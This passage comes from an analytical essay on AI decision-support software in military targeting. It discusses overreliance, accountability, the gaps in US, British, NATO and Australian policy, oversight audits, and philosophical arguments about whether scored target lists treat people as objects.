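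Commanders learn from experience what to expect from a subordinate or a rifle, but an overnight update to a model can make their experience with it out of date. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states must review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. The Cove proposes repeating that review for decision-support software whenever its model is updated, retrained or replaced. It cites the American government's break with Anthropic in February 2026 as an example of how suddenly a supplier can change.

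Some accidents in war have no culprit, and punishing somebody for an honest and reasonable mistake would be unjust whether or not software was involved. The state can still explain what happened and compensate the victims' families. A greater concern is an army that divides its decisions so finely that nobody ever knows enough to be at fault.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues that lawyers unrealistically imagine the commander as a rational person without emotions or biases who stays in control of the tools. Companies then promise software that is even more neutral. She gives the example of a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. If its developers had only typical bodies in mind, it may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat, and an officer who shares their assumption will not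 notice anything wrong.

Greipl would look for human control across a system's whole life, from the choice to buy it to the evaluation of its results. That would include people who had far more influence over the error than the officer did. But unless each of them has a specific duty set in advance, it also makes it easier for them to shift responsibility to one another, as Palantir and Pentagon officials did after the Minab strike.

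### Whether delegating changes the person who delegates

An officer could remain fully answerable in law even as their judgement gets worse. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, base this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it.

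Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom by deciding, just as they become brave by acting bravely. Ringquist and Thompson add that repeatedly deferring to a program also forms a habit, so an officer who approves a thousand recommendations without deliberating becomes the kind of officer who does not deliberate before approving. Better software does not answer this objection, because the habit would form even if every recommendation were correct. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose the software, and they accept that an officer who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence.

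They fear that officers will lose practical wisdom as well as skills such as planning a route. An officer who has forgotten how to plan a route will probably find out on the next attempt, but one who has lost practical wisdom may not notice the loss, because practical wisdom includes the ability to notice that something is morally wrong.

The argument is harder to defend if the software saves lives. Suppose officers working alone wrongly attack 10 targets in every 100, and officers with a program wrongly attack 6. Letting officers practise their judgement on real targets would then cause four more wrongful attacks per hundred, harming people outside the army for the sake of the officers' moral education. Officers would have to practise in exercises instead. Ringquist and Thompson ask for military education to include training against overreliance, but nobody knows whether making decisions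 in exercises, where no one is killed, forms the same habits as making decisions that kill people.

On Aristotle's account, decisions made without a machine can also harm character. He thought people become unjust by acting unjustly, so an exhausted officer who approves strikes in anger every night is forming a habit too. Deciding how far to trust a recommendation also requires judgement about a particular case under uncertainty, and an officer who asks each time what the file leaves out is practising that judgement. The risk to character seems to come from approving without thought, which software makes easy but does not require.

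For *Israel, AI, and the Military*, a 2026 conference paper, the Cambridge anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend interviewed veterans of Israeli intelligence units about the war in Gaza. People who coordinated air strikes encountered the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts. She concludes that these layers of software distanced them from the violence, eroded their capacity for moral reasoning, and let killing proceed faster and on a larger scale. Ringquist and Thompson also discuss Israel's targeting software but make no claim about how it affected its users.

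The interviews are good evidence of what the work involved, since few outsiders have seen it, but weaker evidence that the software damaged anyone's moral reasoning. The interviewees were also serving after the attack of 7 October 2023, under looser rules on civilian deaths and with superiors demanding targets, and any of these could have had that effect. Veterans who regret their part may also be more willing to talk to a researcher. Interviews with people who did similar work in 2014, with less software, would help separate these causes.

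The Australian experiment with filmed encounters examined choices rather than memories. The moral buffer idea predicts that a label falsely identifying a weapon would give the trainee officers an excuse to fire, but Dobos and colleagues found no detectable effect from wrong labels.

This is limited evidence against the buffer, because the trainees knew that nobody would die and that the labels might be wrong. A single session also could not test for a change of character. The researchers counted a choice as ethical if it followed the law of war and the rules of engagement, but practical wisdom matters most where the rules permit several choices, and the clips did not include such cases. Almost half of the trainees had taken a university course in military ethics, yet in one set of clips the trainees decided correctly more often when the stranger was a man than when it was a woman. Greipl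 thinks lawyers imagine an unbiased human judge, which does not match this result.

### What the rules require of the human

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from after the start of the Iran war, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

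Under the 2023 text of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank candidates for the operator. The directive would therefore cover a ranking program built into a missile battery but not the same program on a headquarters computer, even though the headquarters program could influence many more attacks.

Other governments use similar words for the human role, as The Cove shows in its comparison of the policies.

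| Commitment | What it asks for | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| British Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | AI in defence |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | AI in defence |
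| Australian defence AI policy (2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | AI in defence |
| Joint statement by 42 states (2025) | "Meaningful human control" | Autonomous weapons |

The British, NATO and Australian documents are broad enough to cover the software on the officer's screen. None of the phrases in the table makes clear whether 90 seconds and a bare score are enough. A wider British policy also refers to meaningful human control, but lets the form of human involvement vary with the context. Australia did not join the 42 states. Its policy repeats the duty to review new weapons, but its published doctrine does not yet set a standard for an officer who receives a machine's recommendation. In practice, Australians therefore work to whatever standard the partner built into the tool.

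The United Nations has started to consider military uses of AI beyond weapons. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, though such resolutions do not bind states. Governments held informal exchanges on the subject in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, covers decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected civilian harm, which is where decision support is mostly used.

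Three members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July 2026. The bill would ensure that humans make the final decision when American forces use lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A law that required only this would change nothing in the Australian story, because the officer there made the final decision.

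Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack involving AI-recommended targets, and people would review the target carefully at every stage. The system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare. Naming one accountable person would formally close the responsibility gap, but if that person still saw only a score, they would become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they had little control over. The proposal works much better if the named person can also demand the sources and pause the process. The records would need testing too, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

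The Cove proposes procedures that a unit could try without waiting for new policy. The operator would read out the model's name, its score and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. Staff would flag recommendations from a recently updated model. Strikes above a set level of risk would need a second officer's approval, and a later review would record what the model had recommended and what people had verified.

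The most useful proposal is a script for the legal officer. Its first question is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. An officer who cannot answer learns that the AI's score is the only reason for the strike. But the script has five questions, and the legal officer in the story had 30 seconds, or six seconds for each. The script would work only if commanders allowed more time or treated an unanswered question as a refusal.

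### What American overseers found

A 2021 Pentagon memo that applies to decision support sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, told reporters that the memo indicates what the department should do but is not an instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

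GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, so these answers can't show how common these problems are across the department.

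GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found that the office responsible for these efforts had problems with staffing and collaboration. Its responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That is one person for every 126 reported uses, though the division mainly gives guidance and does not review each system itself. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan. A council meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter defining its responsibilities.

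The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing, though its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. A January 2026 strategy prioritises adopting AI quickly.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* records a hearing on whether existing law can cope with decision-support systems and automated targeting. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House that holds hearings but cannot pass legislation. Oliverio reported on the hearing, held on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or a company that builds the systems, so the hearing presented the critics' case without a response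 from either.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) examined the staff and procedures that are supposed to limit civilian deaths, whatever technology finds the targets. Its May report covered an August 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, but it had not fully achieved any by the deadline at the end of September 2025. The committee in charge did not assign the offices primarily responsible for the actions until December 2024.

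In February 2025 two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped holding committee meetings, lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and stopped funding a shared system for data on civilian harm. The inspector general warned that the department may no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the recommendation to make one remained unresolved.

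The data system had been due to start operating on 1 October 2025. Records of who died in past strikes are one of the few ways an army can check whether targets with a score of 0.94 are correctly identified 94 per cent of the time.

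## Whether people in war come to be treated as objects

Even if the man who scored 0.94 on the Australian officer's screen was a fighter and the strike killed nobody else, some philosophers would object that he was killed as an item on a list. They call this objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. Better software or a clearer chain of responsibility would not answer their objection.

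Most writing on this subject concerns autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that these extreme cases divert attention from the decision-support tools that AI companies are helping to build now. Each argument also needs to be checked separately before it is applied to decision support, because an objection to a weapon that selects its own targets may fail when an officer approves each strike.

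### Seven ways to treat a person as a thing

*Objectification* (Nussbaum, 1995) is the usual starting point. The essay is mainly about sex but also discusses slaves and factory workers. In it, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing, only some of which apply to a man on a scored target list.

| Feature | What the objectifier does | A man on a scored target list |
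|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Uses the person as a tool | Rarely, since the army wants him gone |
| Denial of autonomy | Treats the person as unable to choose | Possibly, if the score predicts his conduct from other men's |
| Inertness | Treats the person as unable to act | No, the army fears what he can do |
| Fungibility | Treats the person as interchangeable | Yes, if any man with that score would do |
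| Violability | Treats the person as something one may break | Yes, but this is true of every enemy soldier |
| Ownership | Treats the person as property | No |
| Denial of subjectivity | Ignores the person's experience and feelings | Usually, since the score leaves them out |

Violability can't be the complaint, because all war involves it. That leaves interchangeability, autonomy and subjectivity.

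Treating people as interchangeable is not always wrong. An infantryman who fires at someone because of his uniform would fire at anyone else wearing it, and the same indifference to identity protects any soldier who surrenders. Nussbaum notes that people can treat others as interchangeable and still regard them as autonomous. It is more troubling when an army wants a certain number of targets and cares little who they are. The Israeli officer known as B., for example, described attacking at a lower threshold because targets had run short.

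A score that predicts a man's conduct from what men with similar phone records did may miss his own choices, such as a recent decision to desert. Such a prediction does not by itself deny his autonomy, since people predict each other's behaviour all the time without insult. It does when nothing he chooses to do, including deserting, could get him off the list.

If an officer who reads a man's score denies his subjectivity, the officer does so by acting as though the man's experience had no bearing on the decision, not by believing that he feels nothing. Knowing more about the man's inner life might not stop the officer from treating him as an object. Nussbaum points out that someone who uses a person as a tool may need to pay close attention to that person's feelings. For example, an analyst might study how much a man misses his children to guess which night he will come home.

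Whether someone is treated as an object also depends on context. Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with using a sleeping lover's stomach as a pillow, if he wouldn't mind and is generally treated as more than a pillow in the relationship. Hospitals rank patients for transplants by a score, which some patients may dislike, but the purpose of the ranking is to treat them, and they can question it. A man on a target list can't question his score, and it wasn't calculated for his benefit.

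### A wrong to the target or a change in the killer

People use "objectification" for two different claims. The first is that the army wrongs the target, and the second is that people who work with scores come to care less about those they kill. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, an officer could grieve over a man he had no good reason to kill. Psychologists can study officers' attitudes, but their results won't establish whether the army wronged the target.

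The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), distinguished two ways of denying that others are fully human. In the animalistic form, people see others as coarse, irrational or childlike. In the mechanistic form, they see them as cold, passive and lacking in individual depth, more like machines. Soldiers who call the enemy vermin are dehumanizing them in the animalistic way. An analyst who calls a man "item 14" might be dehumanizing him in the mechanistic way, or might be using a convenient label, like a nurse who mentions "the appendix in bed six". Researchers could investigate this by asking people how much feeling and individuality they think the man has, and comparing the answers of those who saw his score with those who saw a fuller file.

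### Killing someone for a reason about him

Many of the later arguments draw on an essay from the Vietnam years. In *War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tries to explain why some acts are wrong in war even when they would save lives. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Hostility is a relation between persons, in war as elsewhere.
2. Hostile treatment of a person needs a justification in something about that person.
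3. It must therefore address him as a subject, who could recognise himself as its object.
4. An attack on someone who is merely the easiest route to a goal fails this test, whatever good it does.

Nagel calls an attack of the last kind "a purely bureaucratic operation". A soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him passes the test, but he would fail it by shooting the man's wife and children nearby to distract him, even if this let him capture the man alive. Nagel also tentatively suggests that one should be able to justify the act to its victim. A soldier could say "It's either you or me" while bayoneting an enemy, but nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by saying they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender.

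Attackers can meet the test without knowing the victim's name. Gunners who shell the battery covering the bridge never see its crew, but they could tell the crew, "You were firing on our boats." For the man with a score of 0.94, the answer depends on what the score is based on. If it is high because he fired a mortar from the orchard on Tuesday, the attackers have a reason that is about him. They hardly have one if it is high because the people he phones also phone fighters.

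A defender of the software can reply that the army kills a man because he is a fighter and uses his score only as evidence of that, much as a court uses a fingerprint to identify who broke a window. That seems largely right, but some evidence has very little to do with the person himself.

Suppose 94 of the 100 men in a village are fighters, and an army picks one at random. He is 94 per cent likely to be a fighter, yet everything the army knows about him would be equally true if he were one of the other six. Now suppose an informant reports seeing a particular man carry a mortar, and such reports are right 94 times in 100. This man is also 94 per cent likely to be a fighter, but if he had never carried a mortar, there would probably be no report. An army that killed 100 men on either basis would expect six of them not to be fighters. Somebody who counts only deaths will therefore see no difference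 between the two, unlike somebody who thinks a killing needs a reason that concerns the person killed.

Most scores fall between the village and informant examples. They use facts about the man, such as his contacts and movements, but many of those facts would be the same if he were a fighter's cousin rather than a fighter. Human Rights Watch warns of states treating probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. One problem, as the village example shows, is that the number alone isn't enough to tell which kind of evidence produced it.

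### A human decision before each death

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012) that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that this is morally and legally legitimate. The argument requires both that lethal force is legitimate only if somebody has judged it to be so and that a machine's calculation does not count as such a judgement.

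Approving a strike isn't the same as judging it legitimate, so human approval of every strike isn't enough to satisfy Asaro. An officer who confirms only that a target is male hasn't judged whether the strike is legitimate, and on Asaro's premises that is hardly better than sending a robot. A lawyer and a commander who work through the evidence with a program's help have done what he asks. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* similarly observes that some of the moral arguments against autonomous weapons support particularly restrictive readings of "meaningful human control". People who rely on those arguments can't consistently accept a button press as control.

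Christof Heyns, who was the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought that autonomous weapons treat people like objects. He raised concerns about protecting life from these weapons in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), and later called their use "death by algorithm" (Heyns, 2017). *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes his remark that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

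Taken literally, Heyns's objection also applies to much of ordinary warfare. Someone asleep in a house that is about to be bombed can't appeal to anybody, whether a person or a program chose the target, although someone facing a rifleman can at least raise his hands. The fact that most appeals fail would not persuade Heyns to drop the objection, since he wrote "futile or not".

A more modest version of his argument requires only that someone who could show mercy consider the target before an attack. Decision support can meet that condition, unlike autonomous weapons. But an officer needs a reason to show mercy, and one who has 90 seconds and sees only a score won't learn that the man has stopped fighting or is carrying a wounded child.

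### Cruise missiles, corpses and public revulsion

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) starts from Nagel and first considers the argument that war requires a relation between persons, which is missing when a robot selects the target because nobody decides whether that person should die. Sparrow objects that the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relation holds between its victims and the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If a relation of respect is possible with those weapons, it seems possible with a robot.

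Sparrow therefore turns to convention, because what counts as respect depends partly on what people in a society take it to be. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. A public opinion survey found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow interprets as a widespread belief that such killing treats people like vermin. So the officer who launches the robot does have a relationship with its victims, but a disrespectful one, and Sparrow thinks the law should ban such weapons.

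The first part of Sparrow's argument supports the defenders of decision support, because an officer who approves a strike on one particular man has a more direct relation to him than the missile officer has to whoever is at those coordinates. The second part depends on public opinion, and the survey was about robots. People might be as hostile to an officer who approves a score in 20 seconds as they are to robots, but not hostile at all to one who reads the whole file. Sparrow's argument can't be extended to either officer without asking the public about these cases.

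Other philosophers dispute the argument even for robots. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same title, argues that the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Leonard Kahn, in a paper collected in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), accepts that conventional attitudes deserve some respect but thinks this is a weak reason that others often outweigh. Public revulsion has a poor record as a guide to ethics, though Sparrow could reply that it also preceded the ban on chemical weapons.

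### Killing as a system

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that when armies have organised killing as a system, restraint has weakened in two ways. The system sorts people into fixed categories, which hide differences that might have led somebody to spare them. It also divides the work so that few of those involved have to think about its purpose. Renic and Schwarz argue that AI weapons will make both effects worse because they recognise people only as statistical patterns.

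Renic and Schwarz begin their history well before computers. During the Boer War (1899–1902), the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders counted enemy bodies, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was a potential enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said that the count led to "a real incentivizing of death". In the later drone campaigns, according to an unnamed American intelligence source, a hunted man became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", and people eventually stopped using his name. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

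The psychologist Herbert Kelman's work helps explain how ordinary people take part in violence. He thought that people condone violence more readily when an authority orders or tacitly approves it. Routine then removes opportunities to raise moral questions and directs attention to the details of the task. Finally, dehumanisation places the victims outside the group to whom moral rules apply. In a modern headquarters, a respected program might supply some of the authority, and a queue of 80 files an hour would supply the routine.

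Renic and Schwarz write about autonomous weapons, but in all these cases people decided whom to kill. Their argument therefore applies more easily to decision support than Asaro's or Sparrow's does. An officer's approval doesn't interrupt this kind of system, because approval is one of its routine steps.

The same cases are evidence against blaming the software, because Kitchener needed only a tally and the body count in Vietnam would have been as corrupting on paper. They also all ended badly, which is why historians know them so well. Armies also classify people and places to protect them, for example by listing hospitals and schools that pilots must not hit, and Renic and Schwarz accept that the rules of war are a standardised system. Angry soldiers have also burned villages without any system. To know whether sorting people weakens restraint, one would have to compare these campaigns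 with similar ones in which armies did less of it.

### What the approving officer sees

The file on the man in the orchard could take three forms. The first contains only "Item 14, 0.94". The second records that he leads a mortar team, that two independent sources saw him fire on the bridge on Tuesday, and that he is now back at the mortar. The third also records that he is 24, used to teach, and has two daughters.

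On Nagel's account, the second file is the important one because it contains the reason for attacking the target. The third describes the man rather than the soldier, and Nagel holds that an army's conflict is not with a soldier's existence as a human being. Many people will feel that an officer should still know about the daughters, so as to take the death more seriously. Knowing might have that effect, but it could also make the decision depend on how likeable the target is, and an unfriendly mortar team leader with no family deserves the same care.

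Having detailed information about a person does not guarantee respect for them either. Israel's tracking software alerted officers when particular men had come home to their families, and the army then bombed the homes, according to the officers who described the software.

A category can be reason enough to attack the people in it. "The crew of the gun that is shelling us" describes what its members are doing, so an officer who knows nothing else about them could still justify the attack to them. "People who resemble fighters" does not describe anything a particular man has done. Requiring an officer's approval to strike him therefore restores respect for him only if the officer looks for the missing reason and refuses when there isn't one.

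### Artillery and blockade

Armed forces killed people impersonally long before they had algorithms. Gunners fire at map squares, and navies have starved whole ports without anyone deciding which individuals would go hungry. American drones have struck unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern. *Double elevation* (2020) describes autonomous weapons as an intensification of an old search for distance from the enemy, rather than a paradigm shift.

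This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the older methods and condemns only the new one, but it doesn't answer Nagel, who rejects starvation as a weapon even against soldiers and calls napalm an atrocity in all circumstances he can imagine. Sparrow also notes that comparing robots with mines may make people less comfortable with mines.

An army that puts a man on a target list and follows him home is making a claim about him in particular, whereas gunners make no such claim about a soldier who dies under artillery because he was in a dangerous place. The army therefore seems to owe the man on the list better evidence that its claim is true. On this view, a target list needs a stricter standard than a barrage because it is more personal, although the usual complaint is nearly the opposite, that such lists are too impersonal.

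### Angry soldiers and safer civilians

People who kill often dehumanise their victims without any help from algorithms. Lang's *The Psychology of Military Massacre* describes how a few US Marines entered homes in Haditha, in western Iraq, on 19 November 2005, intending to kill the people inside, and did so even while in the same room as them.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin based a case for autonomous weapons on the war crimes that human soldiers commit. *War criminality* (2022), a paper by Article 36, a group that wants to restrict these weapons, quotes a summary of his view that robots would not seek revenge or feel anger or fear. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls Arkin's argument the most compelling one that such weapons could bring moral gains, because human combatants commit war crimes frighteningly often. Renic and Schwarz agree that soldiers commit atrocities in a rage,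 but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and methodical.

Arkin's argument is weaker for decision support, because a person who may be frightened or vengeful still makes the decision. Software might help if it moved the decision from a patrol that has just lost one of its members to a calmer staff some distance away, but it might equally give a vengeful staff more people to target.

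Software could also make war more respectful of civilians by reducing the number killed. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* considers whether dehumanising war is so bad if it reduces cruelty and pain. Sparrow uses the example of a program that lowers the toll from three civilians killed for every ten fighters to two. He answers that the fact that other soldiers typically kill three civilians does not justify killing two deliberately or negligently, and suggests that the standard is perfection, meaning no such killings at all.

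He is equally unconvinced by the claim that civilians would prefer the safer weapon. If an army gives villagers a choice between robots and badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds, they do not freely consent to either by choosing one.

Both points are persuasive against an army looking for permission to attack. They are less persuasive when the attack will go ahead anyway and the staff only has to choose how. The villagers then have a strong interest in the lower death toll, whether or not they consented to anything, and it would be strange to refuse it to them out of respect for the fighters. Sparrow's standard of perfection also doesn't cover civilian deaths that are an unintended side effect of a lawful attack, which proportionality allows within limits. The reply that shares his title goes further and argues that using robots is consistent with respect if using soldiers would be permissible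 in the same situation and robots would kill fewer civilians. These arguments support a program only if it reduces civilian deaths.

### Whether dignity settles anything

Many of these writers say that impersonal killing violates human dignity. Dieter Birnbacher (2016) and Daniel Lim (2019) both doubt that appealing to dignity can support the argument. Lim argues that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, because the critic must first identify a morally relevant difference between a human killer and a machine. He doesn't think the human capacity for emotion is such a difference, because soldiers may feel nothing for their targets when they fire, and what they do feel may make them less respectful.

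Renic and Schwarz concede that dignity is an ambiguous concept, particularly in war, where every weapon maims. A missile injures a body in the same way whoever launches it. They argue that the process of selecting the person is what violates dignity, and hold that people should not be the prey of systems that can't weigh their moral worth.

One way to test the idea is to restate the complaint without the word "dignity". A complaint that nobody checked whether the man was a fighter is about evidence and care. A complaint that he had no chance to surrender is about a protection that the law of war already gives him. A complaint that people find the method degrading rests on convention, as Sparrow's does. What remains may be the thought that a killing should at least matter to the person who does it. That thought doesn't need the word "dignity", which is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't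 already share it.

### Whether scores make people colder

Older experiments suggest that distance can make it easier to hurt someone. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience in the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants gave what they thought were the strongest electric shocks to a man in another room. Only 30 per cent did so when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. But an officer in a headquarters is far from the target whether the screen shows a score or a full biography, so Milgram's result is more relevant to moving officers from the trenches to a headquarters than to replacing paper files with scores.

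Research on charity is more relevant, because it varies only how a person is described. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave about twice as much to help one named girl as in response to statistics about millions. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no such effect. Military targets, unlike hungry children, are also suspected of wrongdoing, and Small and Loewenstein found in 2005 that people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one. A file with a name, a face and a list of attacks might therefore make officers more willing to kill than a number would.

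The military experiments give little support to the fear that a machine's involvement makes killing easier. The Israeli participants discounted intelligence from an AI system, and false labels had no detectable effect on the Australian trainees. But the reported results cover decisions, not how the participants regarded the people on the screen. The Israeli participants may have distrusted the AI system without caring any more about the target.

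The routine Kelman describes also takes much longer to develop than an experiment lasts. The veterans Goodfriend interviewed and the source on the drone campaign had done the work long enough for it to develop, and both accounts describe a loss of moral feeling. But cause and effect might be reversed, since people who have to kill every night may choose cold language to make the killing bearable.

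### An army's own soldiers

An army uses its own soldiers for its purposes, so instrumentality describes their treatment rather well. It rarely describes the treatment of an enemy on a target list, whom the army doesn't use. In Karl Marx's account, as Nussbaum describes it, factory owners value workers for their activity and treat them as interchangeable with other workers and sometimes with machines. A planning program treats soldiers similarly when it compares an infantry company with a group of drones for a river crossing, by cost and by the chance of reaching the far bank.

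Commanders estimated losses long before they had such programs, and a forecast can help the soldiers whose losses it estimates. If the staff expects 60 wounded at the bridge, the medical officer can move surgeons and blood forward tonight. As in the pillow example, much depends on how the army otherwise treats its soldiers. Armies that rescue their wounded, bury their dead in named graves and support the families treat soldiers as more than tools, even though they order some of them to their deaths.

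Soldiers start to be treated as objects when only total losses count. Suppose one plan exposes 1,200 soldiers to a 1 per cent risk of death, and another sends 12 to certain death. Each has an expected loss of 12, so a program that minimises expected losses ranks them equally, though few commanders would. An officer can ask a soldier to accept a small risk that everyone shares, but ordering 12 particular people to die requires a justification that the officer could give to those 12.

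A commander can meet Nagel's test even then. Nagel thinks a rescuer may say to someone left behind on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others," and a commander might say something similar to a rearguard.

A program could also assign danger unfairly through a series of reasonable choices. Suppose ten dangerous missions are to be divided between two battalions of 500 soldiers each. Each mission kills 2 per cent of the more experienced battalion or 3 per cent of the other, depending on which is sent. A program that minimises losses sends the experienced battalion every time, so each of its soldiers has an 18 per cent risk of death, and about 91 die. If the battalions take five missions each, about 119 soldiers die, but nobody's risk is higher than about 14 per cent.

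The commander may still prefer the program's plan because it saves nearly 30 lives. The soldiers could understand that reason if somebody explained it to them, though some would probably think it was the other battalion's turn.

The weights in a planning program can also set how many other people's deaths count as much as one soldier's. Sparrow cites Paul Kahn's argument that armies which pursue war without risk to themselves value their own personnel more highly than the people around the fighting, including people they claim to be rescuing. If the death of one soldier counts as much as the deaths of five villagers, the program will rank a bombardment that kills 40 villagers above an assault that kills nine soldiers. Commanders have made such trades before without writing down a rate. If the army disclosed the rate in the program's settings, the soldiers' families and the villagers' government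 could at least argue about it.
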